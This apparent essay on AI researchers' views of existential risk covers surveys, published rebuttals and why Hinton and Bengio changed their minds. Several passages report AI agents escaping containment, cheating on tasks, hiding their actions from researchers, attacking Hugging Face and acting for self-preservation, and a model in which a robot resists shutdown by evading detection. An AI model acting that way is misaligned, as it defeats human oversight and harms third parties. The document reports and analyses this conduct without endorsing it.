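If they were three times as likely to reply, the share would be about 32%. Either way, the true median would be below 5%, and the headlines would be wrong. But about a third or more of researchers would still put the chance at 5% or higher, which is too many to say the field agreed that the risk was negligible.

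### The 3% who put extinction first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, criticized AI Impacts for treating researchers as oracles and asking them for probabilities of catastrophe. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers. Their survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and found that only 3.4% concerned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% that concerned hype. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

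The two teams have also disagreed about response rates. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6% for the UCL survey, while AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4% and compares it with its own 15%. Both UCL figures are correct. The 7.6% counts the roughly 7,600 people who started the questionnaire, and the 4% counts only the 4,260 whose answers the team kept because they finished it and ticked a consent box. AI Impacts' 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer comparison.

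The same group of people could produce both of these seemingly contradictory survey results, because AI Impacts asked how likely something is and UCL asked what worries people most. The figures below are invented.

| Researchers | Chance they give an extremely bad outcome | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1% | Misinformation, bias or hype |
| 20 | 5% | Jobs |
| 28 | 10% | Criminals and others misusing AI |
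| 7 | 40% | Losing control of advanced AI |
| 3 | 60% | Human extinction |

Among these 100 people, the median answer in the middle column is 5% and the mean is 8.8%. Thirty-eight give at least 10%, and ten give at least 25%. These figures match what AI Impacts found in 2023. Yet only three of the 100 name extinction as their greatest worry.

The 28 people in the third row account for most of the result. They think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a machine they may not expect for decades, and they know that criminals are using AI now, so they name criminal use as their worry. An advocate of the risk arguments would object that a 10% chance of losing everyone should outweigh almost any amount of fraud. Perhaps it should, but the UCL team asked what people did worry about, and people rarely worry in proportion to probability times harm.

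The UCL team counted existential risk (3%) separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together the four categories come to about 10%, or slightly less if some answers fell into more than one, which is similar to the share for malicious use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because related concerns were counted separately. She still thinks such fears are a small part of the picture.

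She is right that existential risk does not dominate most AI researchers' worries, and the UCL survey is the best evidence for this. But the survey can't show that they think the risk is negligible, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts who answer new questions every few months and explain their reasoning. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered for a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

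| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They do not continue the AI Impacts series, because killing a tenth of humanity is far short of extinction, and people could lose control of their future without dying in such numbers. But the panel does address Dietterich's complaint about assumptions, since each forecast is for a specified scenario. The experts' estimate for the century is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Two researchers could therefore agree about how dangerous a very capable machine would be, but give very different overall risks because they disagree about whether one will be built.

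The panel disagreed partly about how large AI disasters would be. Several forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before any disaster killed a tenth of the world's population. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### Important, but not yet

The typical researcher in 2016 gave catastrophe a 5% chance, yet the field said little about it. Two other questions from that year's survey help to explain why. Grace's team showed respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine would deliver exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Seventy percent agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only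 about 8% thought it more valuable.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found this disturbing. He compared the researchers to people who agree they should give their spare money to the poor but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them look weird. He also offered a kinder reading, that the researchers saw little point in starting so early.

The more charitable interpretation fits the data better. In 2016, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Someone who expects such a machine in the 2060s, and has no idea how it will work, can reasonably doubt that a paper written today will make it safer. McCarthy expressed a similar view when he wrote to Michie in 1972. In terms of the earlier cost-benefit model, researchers gave the argument a decent chance of being right but doubted that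 early work would help.

Another survey answer may explain why so little of this reached the public. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could believe that and also give human extinction a 5% chance. If a journalist called about killer robots, that researcher would probably spend the interview correcting misunderstandings and never mention the 5%. To outsiders this would look like dismissal, even if nobody feared losing funding.

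After 2016, researchers mainly changed their view of how much priority the subject deserved. The share who thought society should give AI safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 68% in 2019 (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) and 70% in 2023. All three surveys defined safety research broadly enough to include work unrelated to superintelligence. Between 2016 and 2023, the share who called Russell's problem very important, or among the most important in the field, also rose, from 39% to 54%. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years, and even in 2023 respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems.

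Since then some researchers seem to have gone further. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. According to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), a November 2026 survey found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

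None of this directly shows what researchers thought in the decades when they said least about the risk. Grace notes in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that Michie's poll came about thirty years before any other known survey on human-level AI. One large collection of forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980. The half of Michie's respondents who saw a real risk may have passed that view on to their students, or they may have dropped it when human-level AI did not arrive. By 2016, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been debated for two years, so the 5% from that year's respondents might partly result from attention that the risk had not received in earlier decades.

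A few small polls from just before Müller and Bostrom's survey add a little evidence. Two of them, taken in 2009 and 2011 at conferences that attracted enthusiasts for the subject, reached only 21 and 35 people. The best evidence on mainstream opinion comes from a poll at a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Participants included many prominent researchers, a group of graduate students and every surviving member of the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name. They voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said it would never happen. The published results include no question about risk, but people who held either view had little reason to worry about an AI takeover at the time.

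## Did the published rebuttals answer the arguments?

Surveys can measure how worried AI researchers were, but not whether those who dismissed the risk had an answer to the arguments for it. Many sceptics published objections. Yampolskiy lists 35 objections by name in his catalogue, from "Superintelligence is Impossible" to "Let the Smarter Beings Win".

He describes four of the objections as common or frequent: superintelligence is too far off, people can always turn a machine off, an AI without a body can't hurt anyone, and the people who worry about safety don't write code. Each takes about a sentence to state, and he reports hardly any reasoning behind them. Sceptics put more work into two others. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, explained why he thought machines would have no drive to control people. Other writers argued that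 limits on computation, or the complexity of software, would stop a machine from improving itself.

Yampolskiy is an advocate, and his replies are short. He answers doubts about whether superintelligence is possible by multiplying a tiny probability by "the infinite value of the Universe", which is Pascal's mugging with an unlimited reward. But some objections deserved little more than a short reply. He reprints Stuart Russell's list of remarks that AI researchers would probably regret, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

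The better objections attack a particular step of the argument. Two popular ones attack none.

| Objection | Step it attacks | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is too far off | None; it denies that the problem is urgent | Weakened, though nobody has built a superintelligence |
| Intelligence will not explode | Self-improvement | Slightly weakened for small gains, untested for large ones |
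| Machines have no drive to dominate | Resisting shutdown and gathering resources | Refuted in its strict form, untested in a milder one |
| People can switch machines off | The conclusion that people could not stop a superintelligence | Weakened for current systems, untested for superintelligence |
| The subject distracts from present harms | None; it concerns priorities | Mostly a value judgement |

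### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might overcrowd Mars one day, he argued, but nobody could do anything useful about it before anyone had landed there. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought the worry came from seeing real progress in one part of AI and underestimating how hard it would be to build a machine with a will of its own.

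Neither man showed that a superintelligence would be safe. Russell replied to Ng that the world was already spending heavily on human-level AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. That answers Ng's joke well, but it answers less well his serious point that early work wouldn't achieve anything.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to show with a poll that experts weren't worried. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages for the 80 fellows who replied (41%), which work out as follows:

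| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. He also quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

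Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, which put him among the experts who supposedly saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the 29 highly cited researchers who answered them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

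Etzioni's dates did not contradict Bostrom's either, because more than half of Bostrom's respondents also put a 50% chance of even human-level AI more than 25 years away. Bostrom thought the experts' median estimates gave too little weight to later dates.

Dafoe and Russell mainly argued that a risk should not be dismissed because it is far off. They said that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also warned about expert confidence, noting that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They were too generous to their own side when they wrote that, to their knowledge, none of Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had ever called superintelligence imminent. Good had guessed in 1962 that the intelligence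 explosion would come in 1978.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had accepted an apology he sent by email. He was glad that everyone agreed on avoiding personal attacks, on using data to assess the risk, and on the media's misrepresentation of Bostrom's work. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He didn't explain why a danger more than 25 years away should not count, though he could have used Ng's point about useless early work.

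Ten years later, nothing has contradicted the fellows' forecast, since none of them expected superintelligence by 2026 and nobody has built one. Forecasts that put powerful AI many decades away have done much worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years.

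Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, but he still underestimated it. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

Forecasters looking a year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Todd also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters predicted. Rapid progress on tests has not yet produced a machine that can replace people across the economy, but Brooks's "few hundred years" now looks very hard to defend.

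### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The most careful of these rebuttals attacks Good's chain of improvement. Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

How fast a machine improves depends on the design effort that goes into it and on how hard each further improvement is. In Bostrom's version, people supply a constant amount of effort, the machine adds effort in proportion to its own intelligence $I$, and difficulty falls in exact proportion to $I$. If people supply one unit, this gives

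$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{difficulty}} = \frac{k\,(1+I)}{1/I} = k\,I\,(1+I).$$

Bostrom sets $k$ by assuming that people working without the machine's help would double its intelligence every 18 months. In the model, a machine that starts at $I = 1$ then doubles its intelligence in seven and a half months and becomes infinitely intelligent after 18 months.

Almost everything depends on the assumption about difficulty. The three cases below start at the same speed and differ only in that assumption.

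| As the machine becomes more intelligent, further improvement gets | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Easier in proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Neither easier nor harder | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Harder in proportion | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

Thorstad thinks discoveries will get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty new approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research as the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because machines would run out of easy discoveries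 too.

His next objection is about bottlenecks. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving AI also requires factories, mines and power stations, and nobody can suddenly start building them thousands of times faster. Chips face physical limits too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

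Thorstad also argues that each increase in computing power adds less intelligence than the last. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has led only to linear gains in performance.

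The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds. Whether progress looks explosive depends partly on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

Thorstad's objections rest on a general principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he finds the evidence thin. Chalmers supported the idea that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines mainly by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been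 more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom inferred falling difficulty from the history of computer chips by assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, but the eighteenfold figure suggests that difficulty rose.

Thorstad's objection about diminishing returns is a serious answer to Good and Bostrom, and advocates who claim that a machine will go from human level to vastly superhuman in months have to address it. It is a weaker answer to the argument as a whole. Wiener's version didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not prevent research from going a short way beyond current knowledge. A million copies of a machine only somewhat better than the best people at everything might be enough to cause the harm that advocates fear.

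### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until recently nobody could observe AI improving AI. In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of whether this was happening at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

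The estimate is rough. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis move it between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

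METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and this is the finding that bears most directly on Thorstad. Mowshowitz (2026) lists it among the central conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's explosion.) Mowshowitz expects such a process to go very badly and thinks full self-improvement may be less than a year away.

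Thorstad's objections hold up better against this than Mowshowitz suggests. The first doubling takes 7.5, 10.5 or 15.4 months in the three cases above, even though the long-run results differ by two thousand years. METR's estimate is too uncertain for us to distinguish these cases from one year of faster progress. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns could still appear after a tenfold or hundredfold improvement. But anyone who expected them to cancel out AI's help from the start has to explain that year of faster progress.

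LeCun now makes a similar argument about speed. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are awkward for his argument because people build AI mostly out of mathematics and software.

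### The coffee robot

LeCun's best-known objection is that people want to control resources and influence others because evolution gave them those drives, and that engineers have no reason to build the same drives into machines. He made it in a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes. Etzioni had made a similar argument, and Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes his complaint that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy".

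LeCun also knew the standard reply, that such drives could emerge as means to some other goal. In the story, a robot asked to fetch coffee destroys everything in its path and works out how to stop people from turning it off. LeCun answered that building this robot would take engineers who were both "extremely talented" and "extremely stupid and careless", since they would have left out every obvious safeguard.

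This is closer to Omohundro than it sounds. Omohundro had said that the drives would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", and LeCun was saying that engineers would counteract them. They differed over how hard that would be. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown when the games it expects to save, $pN$, are worth more than the effort $c$. Suppose its designers add a penalty $d$ for resisting, which applies only if people catch it, with probability $q$. The robot now resists only when

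$$pN > c + qd.$$

LeCun is right that a large enough penalty solves the problem as long as $q$ stays well above zero. But a capable robot can also lower $q$ by hiding what it does, and the safeguard then depends on how well people can detect what it hides.

By 2026 there was evidence about this from real systems. Bengio's blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified", including cyberattacks. He thinks a form of self-preservation may explain some other behaviour, for example when a system finds out that a new version will replace it. He argues that instrumental convergence can produce this goal without anyone giving it to the system.

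Bengio presents this as a hypothesis and offers a second cause. Companies first train these models to imitate human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and to control their circumstances. If imitation is the main cause, LeCun was right that such drives come from evolution, but machines acquired them from human text. Either way, the strict claim that someone has to deliberately program such behaviour is now refuted.

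LeCun interprets the same events differently. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain software during tests (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said.

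Wiener would have agreed with that sentence, since he feared a machine that does exactly what people ask. People set the agents' task, but nobody specified attacking another company as a means of completing it, and Omohundro's claim was about means. LeCun's comment is also hard to reconcile with his earlier post, which relied on engineers not being careless, because he now says that engineers at a leading company were careless.

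The rest of his position still has some merit. Better engineers might well prevent such incidents, and nothing so far shows that they can't. But no one has tested whether they could do it with a machine more capable than themselves.

### Turning it off

The objection that people can always pull the plug has had few careful defenders. Yampolskiy gives it two sentences, replying that people can't just turn off computer viruses, which are very simple malicious programs. His comparison is only partly fair. A virus can run on an ordinary laptop, but the largest AI models need racks of specialised chips in a data centre, and its owner can cut the power.

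An off switch is useful only if people notice that something is wrong, can reach every running copy, and are willing to give up whatever the machine was doing for them. The agents Bengio describes evaded detection, which undermines the first condition, and escaped containment, which undermines the second. The switch is therefore not a complete answer even for current systems. But these agents did so while cheating on tasks, which falls far short of surviving a determined effort to shut them down.

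Brooks gave a better reason for calm in a 2017 essay on mistakes in predicting AI. He argued that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise, because machines would develop gradually and people would have years of experience with less capable ones. The incidents of 2026 fit this fairly well, because the failures came early and people noticed them. But his argument also depends on people learning from such failures, and on the next generation of machines failing as visibly as the last.

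In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the lesson of the Hugging Face attack is simple. He points out that millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems. OpenAI, he writes, took the same technology, removed restrictions and released many agents into a poorly isolated environment because it badly wanted to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

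### Whose story is it?

Newport's essay also contains the best recent version of the complaint that superintelligence distracts people from present harms. In the older version, attention to a distant danger leaves less for bias, fraud or lost jobs. Newport argues that believing in superintelligence causes harm, because people who think the fate of humanity depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" and wants governments to intervene.

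Someone who believes the early risk arguments could accept nearly all of that, because they also worry about reckless racing. Newport's chief example of a present harm is a group of machines that got out of their enclosure. Work on preventing that would address both concerns, so they compete less than the complaint implies.

He is less convincing when he calls self-improvement a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, because METR has now measured at least the beginnings of it. His claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, is much harder to dispute.

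In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from, because they assumed that people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the real dispute is about framing, which the AI industry has controlled, rather than probabilities.

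Ball is right that training a language model does not qualify anyone to estimate the odds of human extinction. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different beliefs about how technology changes over time, such as whether exponential trends continue or level off. Engineers have no special authority on that question, so the finding supports Ball's point. Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden of argument on anyone who says transformation is inevitable.

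Ball's account, though, fits only the recent history. Wiener and Good made their arguments decades before any AI company could profit from them. And neither an industry's motive for telling a story nor a researcher's motive for dismissing it makes the story false.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. He said it is harmless as an occasional topic but does a great deal of harm when it dominates public debate. He also described the alarmed young employees of AI companies as naive and said that many were not really engineers. That can't explain why Hinton and Bengio, both senior researchers, are alarmed too.

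Arguments about who deserves a hearing have an outsized role here because nothing in the record tests the central claim. LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction, Hubinger thinks it has at least a one-in-ten chance, and no experiment has come close to showing who is nearer the truth. The nearest thing to a test is an assessment of current systems, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but calls it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

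One remark on Russell's list is that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will. The lack of such a disaster so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because if AI had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year since 2016, people would still have had about a 90% chance of surviving to 2026.

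## What changed researchers' minds

Several well-known sceptics eventually changed their minds. Their reasons are a clue to why they had been sceptical, because each of the three explanations for their scepticism predicts different reasons for the change.

If researchers had sound reasons for setting the arguments aside, they were waiting for evidence and should have changed their minds when machines improved. If incentives and status held them back, those with the least to lose, such as researchers close to retirement or with careers in other fields, should have changed their minds first. If the arguments were presented in the wrong form, a respected insider should have been able to change minds by restating them, without new evidence.

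The predictions can overlap. A researcher who badly wants to believe that the work is safe may still change their mind when the evidence becomes overwhelming, so the motive can delay the change without preventing it. It therefore helps to know what each person had said beforehand, ideally from a record made at the time.

### Machines that could see

Opinion first shifted between 2009 and about 2014. Bart Selman, who had chaired AAAI's 2009 panel with Horvitz, described the shift in slides for a talk. The panel had seen no great urgency, but five years later Selman noticed a change "among a good fraction of AI researchers". He thought the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work after more than fifty years.

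Perception mattered because researchers had spent decades writing programs that could reason, search and plan, but people had to describe the world to those programs first. Even Stanley, a robot car from 2005, drove around "blind", as Selman put it. Once a program could recognise objects and speech, all the older methods could be applied to what it perceived. The improvement also came as a surprise, because many researchers had given up on neural networks. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed vastly more data and computing power.

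The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, supports this account. Tom Mitchell, who had served on the 2009 panel, told the magazine that twenty-five years earlier he had felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew, but that he no longer felt that way. He still thought they lacked a good way to put the pieces together. In January 2015 AI researchers met Bostrom and other advocates in Puerto Rico, and many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial".

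By then, however, Bostrom's book was out, eminent scientists such as Martin Rees had spoken up, and Elon Musk had pledged $10 million for research on AI safety. *The New Yorker* noted that researchers applied for Musk's money instead of mocking him. Selman's explanation is plausible, but a researcher who followed money or reputation would have changed position at about the same time.

### Hinton and the year 2070

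In 2015, eight years before he changed his mind about superintelligence, Geoffrey Hinton gave the keynote talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. He was also working half-time for Google. A reporter wrote down what he told Bostrom afterwards. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

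*The New Yorker*'s reporter then asked Hinton whether people could control such a machine. He answered that there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. So in 2015 he already accepted the most disputed part of the risk argument, and he disagreed with Bostrom mainly about when such machines would arrive.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. He told Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He remembered his earlier view accurately, since the year he had named in 2015, 2070, was then 55 years away.

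Hinton gave two technical reasons. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that he had seen from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, how capable such systems could become. He had also concluded that digital minds have an advantage over brains. In a talk covered in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he explained that many identical copies of a model can each learn something different and pass it on to all the others, whereas a person who learns quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly.

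Hinton's argument about control had hardly changed. In *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), he asked for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He also said that a machine able to set its own subgoals would quickly learn that gaining more control helps it achieve the others, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

People disagree about why Hinton left Google. Fortune (2024) wrote that he retired so he could warn the public without corporate constraints. Hinton told an interviewer for the University of Edinburgh that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. The bleak answer he gave a magazine reporter in 2015 suggests that Google was not silencing him. But that was a single remark at a conference, and he may well have found it easier to campaign publicly once he had no employer to embarrass.

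By Hinton's own account, curiosity was the stronger incentive. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of a 2023 *New York Times* article, when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Curiosity affected what Hinton did more than what he believed. He kept building the technology while expecting it to end badly, rather than persuading himself that it was safe.

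By the autumn of 2026 he could point to real incidents. In September he cited the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents worked together and hid their actions from researchers (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he said that people had dismissed rogue agents as science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". He estimates the risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. In November he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that the chance was "significant".

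Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had answered in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Some certainly were, such as his 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists, whom hospitals still need. But Hinton gave up his 2070 date because he came to think that date was too late.

### Bengio's confession

Yoshua Bengio disagreed with more of the argument than Hinton did. In January 2016 he told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI. He thought runaway self-improvement was "not how AI is built these days", because programs learned slowly, from millions of examples, and in very specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs, but agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences.

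That was a fair description of AI in 2016. Bengio also said he would consider a machine to understand language when it could read a paragraph and answer any question about it roughly as a person would, which he thought was still far off. Less than seven years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which came close enough for many people to use it to answer questions about text.

Bengio says ChatGPT changed his mind. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter of 8 October 2026 to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, he wrote that when ChatGPT came out "the cognitive dissonance became too much" (Bengio, 2026). He had not been able to face the idea that his life's work could do harm. He wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time.

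Bengio's confession is the best direct testimony for the incentives explanation. He is the most cited computer scientist of all time, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). His letter also urges employees of AI companies to leave and describes LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, as short of people like them. Readers who recognise themselves in the confession are more likely to quit, so he had a reason to put it strongly, though that doesn't make it untrue.

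His 2016 objections and his confession can both be sincere. The objections were reasonable at the time, so he did not need a motive to hold them. A motive would do more to explain why he kept his concern low-key over the next six years, while language models improved quickly.

Argument alone may also have moved Bengio a little. In *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2016 interview, a PhD student in his laboratory wrote that they had talked about the issue several times and that he "has moved". No breakthrough in AI prompted those talks. They slightly support the wrong-form explanation because an insider was making the case in person, though a student has little of the authority that explanation relies on.

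If salaries had been decisive, Bengio should have changed his mind well before Hinton. Knight (2018) pointed out in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* that Hinton and Yann LeCun had joined Google and Facebook, while Bengio stayed a full-time professor, though he did co-found a company, Element AI, in 2016. Bengio moved only about six weeks before Hinton's announcement, when he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems.

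A podcast transcript from The Singju Post (2026) describes him as having since moved from deep anxiety to a more optimistic focus on systems that are safe by design.

### Aaronson and Hofstadter

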